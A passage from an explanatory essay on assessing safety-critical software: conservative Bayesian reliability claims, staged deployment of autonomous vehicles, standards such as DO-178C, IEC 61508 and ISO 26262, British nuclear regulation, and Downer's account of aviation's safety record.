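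The backup claim has to hold when the main claim fails. If it has only a 90% chance of holding then, and the risk is still 10^-2 when it doesn't, the passenger's overall risk is about 10^-4, ten times what it would be with a certain backup. Relying on culture for both claims is weak because, if the main claim fails because engineers skipped checks, the same engineers may have skipped the checks behind the backup. A physically separate and much simpler safety system, verified by another team, would be a better basis for the backup claim.

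Safe operation then reduces the risk further. Suppose fifty aircraft of the new type each make four flights a day, and the assessor begins with Strigini's 90% confidence and no backup claim. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives a method for calculating the worst-case risk after any number of flights without an accident. After five days, or 1,000 flights, that risk has fallen from one in a thousand to about one in 25,000. It reaches one in a million after about 43,000 flights, or seven months. For testing without process evidence, Strigini and Fenton's rule of thumb is that the expected failure rate is about 1/N after N successes, so reaching one in a million would require a million flights. By comparison, the 90% prior cuts the number of flights by a factor of more than twenty. The backup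 claim of 10^-4 reduces the worst-case risk only for about the first 10,000 flights, because by then the aircraft's own record has ruled out anything much worse.

### Releasing a few at a time

The passenger's risk is highest when a system first enters service, which is a good reason to carry few passengers at that stage. For staged deployment of this kind, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much longer a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen level, such as 5%. They call this amount of future operation the "confidence horizon". They do not try to show that the system meets its lifetime target.

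In the simplest version, prior confidence is the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. The confidence horizon is a fixed multiple, k, of the operation completed so far without a mishap. With a prior of 0.92, k is 5, so a hundred vehicle-years of clean operation support confidence in another 500. The worst case is a fault that had a 70% chance of staying hidden through the first hundred vehicle-years but has only a one-in-six chance of staying hidden through the next 500.

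| Size of next stage, as a multiple of all past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

A developer that expands in very small steps needs hardly any prior confidence, while one that expands from a pilot to a hundred times as much operation needs almost all of its 95% confidence in advance. Even in the middle of the table, most of the confidence comes from the prior. If the system has a 92% chance of being free of faults, the risk that it ever has a mishap is at most 8% before the pilot starts. The clean pilot lowers that limit to 5% for the next stage.

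The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. With a constant fleet and k = 5, one clean year supports five more. If the fleet grows steadily from zero, its total operation increases with the square of time. Reaching six times the past total then takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so one clean year supports only 1.45 more. For any k, a fleet growing this way gets √(k + 1) − 1 further years from each clean year.

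Sudden growth has a bigger effect. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot of five vehicles that runs for two years without a mishap. At that size, the fleet has a horizon of another ten years. When a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months, which leaves more time to notice a problem and react. A company with a good safety culture would presumably accept the slower start, and an assessor can check whether it did.

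Aircraft software certification may already work roughly like this. *Indefeasible Assurance*, by the computer scientist John Rushby, presents the method as a rational reconstruction of that process. A new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so flight tests need only justify perhaps the first six months of operation. Experience from those months then supports the next six, when more aircraft are flying, unless something goes wrong and the regulator grounds the fleet.

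The method suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, where engineers may plausibly have removed every dangerous fault. That is implausible for a car on public roads. Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation for the first months of road tests, when a very low accident rate has nearly the same effect as a rate of zero. With 80% confidence in such a rate and a required 90% chance of no mishap, k is 3, so each vehicle-month without a mishap supports three more. A developer could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there were no mishaps, those 13 vehicle-months would support another 39, or just over four months for the nine cars.

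The calculation no longer applies after a single mishap, because a mishap proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a car that is supposed to go 100 million kilometres between serious accidents should not have one in the first 100,000. The method stops working later, when a large fleet is bound to have some accidents. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since solved a more general version that allows for past failures. Their version also lets the assessor give separate probabilities for several ranges of failure rate, so it can include something like a backup claim. But they warn that an assumption that is cautious for one question may not be for another, so the assessor has to find the worst case separately for each claim.

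### Koopman's objection

Koopman included staged deployment in Positive Trust Balance, but he argues that a clean testing record is not enough to justify more testing. In his *SCSC Talk* (2022), given at a Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar, he argues that "bootstrapping" from test mileage exposes other road users to undue risk. He says the same of bootstrapping that starts from the belief that the system is probably perfect, and of the gradual release of software updates.

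Suppose a developer believes its cars are safe, but they are ten times as dangerous as human drivers. They still have a 90% chance of completing their first million miles without a death. If the developer then drives three million more, the chance of getting through both stages without a death is 65%. The pilot will probably look like a success, and a death in a later, larger stage will reveal the problem. Bishop and colleagues' method limits that risk but does not address who should bear it. A company and its investors may accept a 5% chance of a mishap, but pedestrians have not agreed to it.

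The developer can reduce the danger by counting near misses as mishaps, which Bishop and colleagues allow. If the dangerous cars had a hundred near misses for every death, they would almost certainly have a near miss in the first million miles, and the expansion would stop. This works only if somebody notices the near misses and reports them even when that delays the launch.

Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on mileage. At each stage, a developer would have to show that its argument for safety still held, not just that nobody had been hurt. The two approaches overlap, because the prior confidence in Bishop and colleagues' method has to come from something like a safety case. Koopman's proposal is better at catching a developer whose cars have been lucky. But it also requires judgement about how good the argument is, and someone has to put a number on that judgement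 if the regulator wants to know the risk.

Large fleets collect evidence quickly, as Jones (2025) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on the system-safety mailing list, dismissing the centuries that RAND calculated for 100 cars as "just silly". A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. But putting 100,000 cars on the road is the decision that the evidence was supposed to justify. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people in those five months.

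### New software and new roads

Strigini, replying to Jones in the same exchange, accepted Koopman's point that a system and its surroundings normally change. But Strigini thought it was still worth calculating the best case, in which neither changes, because many claims fail even then.

Zhao and colleagues worked out what happens when a developer replaces one version of its software with another. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version inherits the whole record and needs no test miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. It can need more miles than the old version did because the assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence that the old version met its target,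 but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

The 100-car fleet would take about ten months to drive the 19 million miles needed to compensate for a 1% doubt. A developer that wants to update its software every month therefore needs an assessor to be more than 99% sure that each update does no harm. If the only evidence were a run of harmless updates, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would require 98 in a row, or more than eight years of monthly releases, just to reach 99%, and someone would have to know that all 98 were harmless. Independent checks on each change could provide better evidence, but only if the assessor knew how often such checks miss a harmful change.

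A new place or season weakens the record similarly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets a strict target in each season, and 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous than the colder ones. A thousand failure-free traffic scenarios in winter then replace only about 120 in summer. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. The reverse case is harder, since success in summer gives less reason for confidence about snow.

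The quality of the developer's own records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a car should intervene to avoid danger. The software can fail by braking when there is no hazard or by missing a real one, and some logs don't show which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who uses such logs may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be conservative.

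## Development standards as evidence about the finished system

Most assessors check whether the developer followed a published development standard and, if so, let the system into service based on that process evidence. Few write down a prior confidence, and usually no one has to state how likely a dangerous failure is.

### Airborne software

The standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in 2011 as a light revision of DO-178B, from 1992. Engineers first analyse the whole aircraft to work out what would happen if each piece of software failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. A typical objective is that reviewers have checked the software's requirements against those of the larger system. Some objectives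 require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Test coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
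| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

Level C adds 36 objectives to Level D, mostly checks on the detailed design, the source code and the tests of both. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, so the main difference between them is that Level A requires twelve more checks to be done independently.

The last column shows how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code, as *Detecting Bugs in Safety-Critical Code* (Dr. Dobb's) describes. Suppose a line of code allows reverse thrust only if the left and right landing gear both carry weight. Statement coverage needs one test that runs the line. Decision coverage needs one test in which reverse thrust is allowed and one in which it isn't. MC/DC needs tests showing that each landing gear can change the result by itself, which takes three: both loaded, only the left, and only the right.

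None of these tests can show whether the landing gear rule is good. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that no objective in DO-178C directly measures how the software affects safety, or even whether it is correct.

Regulators nevertheless accept compliance with development standards as sufficient. American and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of an aircraft type, which engineers translate into a chance of 10^-9 or less per flight hour. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western regulators do not require a demonstration of that rate for design faults, including those in software, and instead accept proof that the developer followed high-quality practices.

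DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The committee that wrote it also judged that the available methods of predicting reliability from development data did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". A regulator who certifies Level A software has therefore found that its developer took the precautions experts consider appropriate when a failure could destroy the aircraft, not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

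The missing failure rate for software causes trouble when engineers calculate the risk of a whole system. According to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), they commonly give software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10^-31. Suppose a system fails if the software and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails. The backup has a failure rate of 10^-2 and the third part 10^-5. With 10^-31 for the software, the third part looks like the only one worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10^-2 for the software, the software and backup fail together at a rate of about 10^-4, ten times the third part's rate.

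European officials have been less willing to rely on process alone for flight controls. At a meeting that Daniels or Tudor attended, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a common fault that disabled all the flight controls. However, Daniels and Tudor found that this refusal rested on a draft that EASA had never formally issued, which relied on a position paper since withdrawn.

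### Integrity levels in factories and cars

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, does attach numbers to its levels. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the level limits failures per demand. For a system that works continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. An annex gives the failure-free experience that an existing program needs in order to qualify for each level at 95% confidence:

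| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 300 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million (about 340 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 3,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 30,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million (34,000 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 300,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

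These are the zero-failure rule's figures for the strict end of each band, but developers of new software do not have to produce them. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls it an "apparent oddity" that a safety function receives a reliability target with its SIL, but nobody has to demonstrate that the software meets it. Developers apply a list of recommended methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had demonstrated the target to an assessor, and thought such demonstrations should be routine.

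They also warned against "plugging in the numbers" from the annex, because future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. In one case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of service in places with good reception would not have exposed the dependence.

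ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and depend on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but none for software.

ISO 26262 also has explicit requirements on safety culture, which DO-178C lacks. A company must create, foster and sustain a safety culture, give the people responsible for safety enough authority to do their jobs, and have a process for reporting and resolving safety problems. An annex lists signs of good and poor cultures. Signs of a poor culture include rewarding staff for cost and schedule over safety, and choosing reviewers who are likely to agree. But the list is only guidance, and the standard has no method for converting an assessor's opinion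 of the culture into a probability that the car is safe. Graydon and Holloway note that even the standard's general aim, to "help avoid" risk, is too vague to test.

### Two legs in British nuclear regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants evidence about the product as well. For a computer-based safety system, it expects an argument with two "legs": production excellence, meaning that the manufacturer developed the system well, and independent confidence-building measures. EDF Energy, which runs British nuclear power stations, describes the first leg in its slides (2024) as an assessment of the manufacturer's processes. The plant's operator or its agent carries out the second, concentrating on what the system will do at that plant.

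Statistical testing is one of these measures. Engineers describe how often each kind of situation should arise in real use, and a computer draws test cases at random from that description. If every response is correct, engineers use the zero-failure rule to calculate an upper limit on the chance of failure per demand.

The method suits a reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when it detects dangerous conditions. At the Sizewell B power station, engineers tested the final version of the software on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, for which the rule requires about 4,600. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* reports that EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment for a later reactor design, the UK EPR, and possibly 50,000 on a simulator. If all 50,000 simulator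 tests passed, they would support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, provided that the simulator behaved like the equipment.

Such modest targets are acceptable because, as Bishop and colleagues note, each system is only one of several layers of defence. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year. A protection system that fails once in 1,000 demands would miss one about every 1,000 years. If a second system of a different design had the same failure rate and failed independently, both would miss the same shutdown about once in a million years, though testing could not confirm that.

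At these targets, tests can overcome a sceptical assessor's doubts about the manufacturer. If the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the software is a hundred times better than the limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, then by Zhao and colleagues' formula, 5,000 tests without a failure raise confidence that it is within the limit to about 94%. If the assessor starts at 50%, the same tests raise confidence to above 99%. But for flight software, a feasible amount of testing hardly changes the assessor's initial confidence.

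The second leg can catch faults that a careful manufacturer overlooked, equipment that does not suit the plant, and procedures that staff followed only on paper. It often includes code analysis as well as tests. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes what the safety consultancy Adelard finds when it examines software that already has a safety certificate. In one widely used industrial control system, an automated tool flagged 2,462 possible defects. Analysts reduced these to eight significant findings in about 120,000 lines of code.

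One of the eight faults involved a clock that the program read in two halves. If the clock ticked over between the two readings, the program got the wrong time. Stroud calculated that this would happen about once every 20.8 years on one device, but every four months at a site with 60. If every wrong reading were dangerous, this fault alone would cause dangerous failures at more than five times the highest rate SIL 2 allows, though many wrong readings may be harmless. Statistical tests would probably have missed it, since 5,000 one-minute tests last only three and a half days.

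Daniels and Tudor object to statistical testing on similar grounds. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and then fails on the next leap day. By the zero-failure rule, those hours support only a claim of one failure in about 11,700 hours, which the program meets. The objection is stronger when testers run many copies at once. A thousand copies running through 2017 would log 8.76 million hours without reaching a leap day, and all would fail together in 2020. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may be valid for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs, and some protection functions are close to that simple.

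### Whether stricter standards produce better software

Nobody has published defect rates for finished software at the different levels of DO-178B or DO-178C. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) complained that 22 years after the standard came out, there was no public evidence that Level A software had fewer defects than software at lower levels, or that any individual objective made a difference.

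Daniels could cite one comparison, German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), which drew on reviews of British military aircraft programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines. Analysts examined the code without running it and counted anomalies. They found no discernible difference between Level A and Level B. The programming language seemed to matter much more. Programs in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, while Ada programs averaged 25 and programs in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for mathematical proof, averaged four. About 1% of all anomalies had safety implications.

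But Daniels had led one of the teams that did the analysis, and knew that the data could not support the conclusion about levels. In the mailing-list exchange *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) explained that a tight schedule had forced the teams to examine the code before anyone had tested it, and that most of it had not yet been through full DO-178B verification. The teams also counted everything they found, including spelling mistakes in documents. The comparison is therefore almost no evidence of what verification achieves. Even with finished code, it would have been a weak test of the standard, because Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives.

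The same data contain one small success for the standard. The worst program, with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, had a design that did not match its requirements and code that did not match its design. A certification reviewer rejected it, and the manufacturer, Lockheed, replaced it with another supplier's product. The best program's developers specified it formally, wrote it in SPARK and checked it with proof tools. That is encouraging for formal methods, but it was a single program, and its developers may have been unusually good.

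*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study, had already cited an earlier version of German's paper as evidence that MC/DC testing misses bugs that static analysis easily finds. Martyn Thomas, who served on the committee that wrote the study, read Daniels's account and wrote that German's paper "certainly misled me" (Thomas, 2019). MC/DC may well miss such bugs, but finding them in untested code is not evidence that it does.

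Better studies are hard to arrange. In 2014 Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on how to find out whether software safety standards work, and participants first had to decide what "work" meant. A standard might limit the uncertainty about a system's safety, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent developers out, or give certifiers the power to demand improvements. The rejection of Lockheed's supplier is an example of certifiers using that power, but it does not show that the programs that passed had any particular failure rate.

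In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), McDermid considered it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents, and proposed testing instead whether better standards reduce uncertainty more. Confidentiality also limits the evidence. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), assessors described doubtful cases of compliance but could not give details because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

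Daniels proposed an experiment that would avoid the secrecy. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. Another would verify the same program to Level C, then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Both teams would record their effort and the defects they found. This would show how many more defects the stricter checks find, but not how often the remaining defects cause failures. It also would not measure whatever the standard contributes while developers are writing the program.

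### The service record of certified software

The best evidence for DO-178B and DO-178C is that software rarely causes airliners to crash. Daniels and Tudor counted 27,012 commercial jets in service worldwide, and wrote that investigators had never attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software of this kind failing to implement its requirements correctly.

That wording leaves out accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds, slid along the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, and ran off the end. The requirements allowed reverse thrust only once both main landing gears were carrying weight. The software would have passed MC/DC testing because it implemented this faulty rule correctly. Daniels and Tudor place the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in the same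 category and call requirements the "weak link". DO-178C takes the safety requirements from a separate analysis of the aircraft, so even perfect compliance with the standard cannot correct a mistake in that analysis.

The record also reflects pilots' skill. Daniels cited a Boeing 777 that pitched unexpectedly near Perth in 2005 after a unit supplying flight data failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worried that aviation had relied less on automation than people supposed, and that crews were becoming worse at handling its failures.

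A good safety record also doesn't show which part of the development process produced it. Graydon and Holloway suggest that developers' care and attention might produce both compliance and safe software. Some participants in their workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard. Rushby, whom Daniels quotes, thought DO-178B seemed effective, partly because people applied it diligently, but perhaps also because of "safety culture, experience and conservatism" outside the standard. Rushby feared that outsourcing was eroding those advantages. If so, a new supplier could meet every objective in the standard and still produce worse software than the companies that built up the good record.

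Compliance is hard to use as evidence in the Bayesian calculation, which depends on how much more common compliance is among developers of good software than among developers of bad software. Nearly all the software on certified airliners complies, and the programs that reviewers reject never fly, so there is no comparison group.

### Direct evidence and the need for process

The National Research Council committee argued that developers should prove claims about the product itself. Inspectors can judge a batch of bolts from a sample because the same process makes them all alike, but software teams rarely make the same thing twice. The committee accepted that better processes can lead to better software, but found the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. Some certification schemes imply that following the methods for their highest integrity level gives confidence that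 a system will fail less than once per billion hours. The committee wrote that such claims have "no scientific basis".

One approach is for developers to state exactly what the system must do and what they assume about its surroundings, and then to support each claim with tests and analysis. For a radiotherapy machine, one claim might be that the beam never exceeds a certain intensity, and the evidence could be a mechanical interlock and the results of extensive tests on it. For the aircraft in the Warsaw accident, the claim would have been that the software blocks reverse thrust only in the air. Supporting it would have meant justifying the assumption that an aircraft on the ground always has weight on both landing gears, and the developers might have noticed that this was false. The approach resembles a safety case, and UL 4600, a later standard for automated vehicles, also uses it.

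Cost is another argument for direct evidence. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson criticised standards for demanding the same expensive techniques everywhere, whether or not they suited the system. Microsoft spent more on a security certificate for its operating systems than on its own security measures, but believed the certificate was far less effective.

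For very small programs, direct evidence can be complete. Ashmore estimated that a 32-core computer could test all 134 million input combinations of a program with three 8-bit inputs and three 1-bit inputs within a day. If the tests were run honestly and the method of checking the answers was sound, one could believe that the program met its specification without knowing anything about the developer's habits.

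That proviso is the main reply to the committee. Suppose two teams each report 5,000 tests without a failure. One team ran 5,000 new tests on the finished program, while the other fixed faults and repeated the same 5,000 tests until they all passed, which shows only that the program can handle those tests. An assessor can tell the two cases apart only from records of how the teams worked.

The National Research Council committee largely agreed. It wrote that any case for dependability would involve appeals to process, for example to show that the software in service is the same software that engineers tested. It wanted a rigorous process to preserve this "chain of evidence", and thought the quality of the staff should count as evidence too. It also quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who argued that the real value of tests is that they expose weaknesses in the methods and skills of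 the people who wrote the code. When a good team finds a bug, it repairs the code and also looks for the step that let the bug in.

Using process in this way is easier to defend than using it to infer a failure rate, because an assessor can check version records and test logs without knowing how strongly good habits correlate with rare accidents. But records can only protect evidence that exists, and the direct evidence falls far short of what a target of 10^-9 per hour requires. Aviation regulators accept compliance with development standards instead. The committee advised keeping critical components small and simple enough to analyse, and cutting a system's functions if the evidence would otherwise cost too much. It concluded that if no acceptable compromise was possible, the system might be impossible to build with existing technology.

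## Stable designs and service experience as the source of aviation's record

Nobody could have shown in advance that commercial jets would crash as rarely as they do. The sociologist John Downer thinks this safety record comes mostly from about seventy years of experience with aircraft that have changed very little. If aviation's safety culture explains the record instead, developers in other industries have good reason to copy that culture and expect similar results.

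### The accident record

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. The fatal accident rate fell from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025. These figures include turboprops, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets in 2025.

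Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights by larger jets in 2025, a rate of 0.09 per million. Airbus left out Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 whose crash in June killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including it raises the rate to 0.11. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) also leaves it out, and puts the fatal accident rate for 2016–2025 60% below the previous decade's.

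The improvement since the first jets is far larger. The Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data, reports more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969.

Jets now fly enough for their record to confirm a very low crash rate. By the zero-failure rule, confirming a rate of one fatal accident in ten million flights takes 30 million flights without a fatal accident, which the world's jets complete in about ten months. But the record cannot confirm that an individual system meets the regulators' target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That would take three billion failure-free hours, and Boeing counts only 1.97 billion hours for all commercial jets since 1959.

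### Downer's argument

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) begins with the same problem as Butler and Finelli. Engineers cannot test a whole system for long enough, so they test its components and combine the results, usually assuming that backups fail independently.

The result is reliable only if the tests are realistic and the failures are independent. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

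Small differences between a test and real use matter little for most machines, but when the claim is one failure in a billion hours, even a slight doubt about the tests is larger than the claimed failure rate. Downer concludes that tests and calculations could never establish such reliability, and that engineers who relied on them could not achieve it either.

Yet airliners are extremely reliable. Downer explains this by arguing that regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes in a new one will do no harm, and assume that it will be about as reliable. They do not really predict its reliability from tests.

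Aviation's safety record depends on manufacturers changing their designs slowly, which Downer calls "design stability". Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials were expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. Thousands of similar airliners then fly for most of the day, year after year, which reveals rare faults. Investigators find the causes and manufacturers correct them. These corrections accumulate only if later aircraft are similar enough for the old lessons to apply.

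On this view, certification, and perhaps compliance with DO-178C, gets credit for safety that comes from experience with earlier aircraft. Downer's *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) examines American certification, which its subtitle describes as "regulating the social in lieu of the technical". An official who cannot fully assess an aircraft has to judge the people who built it, and those people usually have a long record of building similar ones.

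### A lesson from Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant fell to her death, but the pilots managed to land.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin to prevent this. Metal straps divided it into panels ten inches square. A crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, so that a single panel would flap open and release the air safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed no crack could grow from undetectable to that length between inspections.

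The designers had not allowed for many cracks joining up. Salt water had corroded a joint between two sheets of the skin, which put more stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around adjacent holes in a row of rivets. Each crack had to grow only as far as the next one, and together they suddenly formed a crack too long for the straps to stop. Engineers knew about these small cracks but had not considered them a serious danger.

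In 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its design rules for large aircraft to require evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that widespread cracking would not develop within an aircraft's planned working life.

Downer calls Aloha 243 an "epistemic accident", meaning an accident caused by a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. Laboratory experiments and decades of flying aluminium aircraft had supported the belief, so engineers who were more conscientious would probably have shared it. Culture may still have played a part, since investigators also criticised Aloha's maintenance. The airline replied that it had met every FAA requirement. Either way, the lesson was useful because thousands of other aircraft had riveted aluminium skins. It would have been much less useful if manufacturers had already switched to a different kind of structure.

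### Concorde and newer jets

Concorde is a rough test of what aviation's culture can achieve without a familiar design. It flew more than twice as fast as other airliners, which required a new wing shape, special alloys, unusual landing gear and a higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, with one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000.

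One fatal crash in 50,000 flights gives Concorde a rate of 20 per million. The average for all jets since 1959, from Boeing's totals, is 0.65 per million, and an aircraft with that rate would have had only a 3% chance of a fatal accident in 50,000 flights. Concorde was therefore probably more dangerous than an ordinary jet, but one crash is too few to estimate by how much. Concorde had no fatal accidents before that crash, but even 50,000 flights without one would have supported only a claim that the rate was below about one in 17,000 flights.

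The same industry built and certified both Concorde and ordinary airliners. If culture were enough to make a new design safe, Concorde should have had a better safety record.

Airbus's figures are harder to reconcile with Downer's theory, because the newest designs have the best records:

| Generation of jet | First in service | Typical technology | Fatal accidents per million flights (latest ten-year average) |
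|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (to about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (to about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 (to 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (to 2025) |

Airbus, which makes most of the fourth-generation jets in service, credits the new technology. Loss-of-control accidents in flight are 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. The last two rows cover the same ten years, so a general improvement in the industry's culture cannot explain the difference between them. Part of the difference may come from which airlines fly the newer aircraft.

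Downer can reply that these changes were cautious and that military pilots had already tested them. But if fly-by-wire counts as a small change, it is hard to know in advance what would count as a large one. Downer acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers described the move to composites as radical. A modest change can also go badly wrong. The 737 MAX, a revision of a 1960s design, has had 0.27 fatal hull losses (crashes that destroy the aircraft) per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous version.

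### The case for organisational change

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Safety-III* that many of aviation's most effective safety improvements were in the social and organisational parts of air transport, not just the aircraft. Training, audits, incident reporting and accident investigation work together with the design, so safety does not depend on people or equipment being perfect.

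Airbus also credits regulation, training and a strong safety culture. By the 1980s, for example, airlines commonly trained crews to work as a team and speak up about mistakes, a practice called crew resource management. Accidents fell as this training spread, but designs and regulations were improving at the same time, so the long-term trend cannot show how much each contributed.

Airlines that fly similar aircraft can have very different accident rates. According to IATA, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, while North Asian airlines had 0.14. Airlines in both regions buy most of their jets from the same few manufacturers, so design stability cannot explain this 38-fold difference. Runways, air traffic control, weather and aircraft age may account for much of it, and the African figure is based on only about three accidents a year. Airlines that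 had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest, though some of that gap probably exists because well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit.

These comparisons suggest that how an airline operates matters a great deal, but they do not show that shared values are the reason. Leveson is sceptical of the research on high-reliability organisations, and writes that companies that followed its principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years, including the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In Leveson's view, successful industries look for hazards and design the whole system to control them. Aircraft makers, for instance, use connectors that mechanics cannot join the wrong way.

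Downer's account also depends on organisational habits. Downer describes investigating crashes thoroughly and delaying profitable innovations as deeply ingrained in aviation's culture. The disagreement is about whether such habits would work as well without a huge number of flights to learn from. Even in aviation, people learn from accidents unevenly. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 in line with their international obligations.

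### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power has had dedicated regulators and formal safety assessments for decades, but it has far less experience to learn from than aviation. About 400 commercial reactors of several basic types and generations were operating in early 2011, and builders had adapted even similar reactors to local conditions. Leveson notes that operating data have improved safety in both industries, but Downer argues that lessons from one reactor often apply poorly to another.

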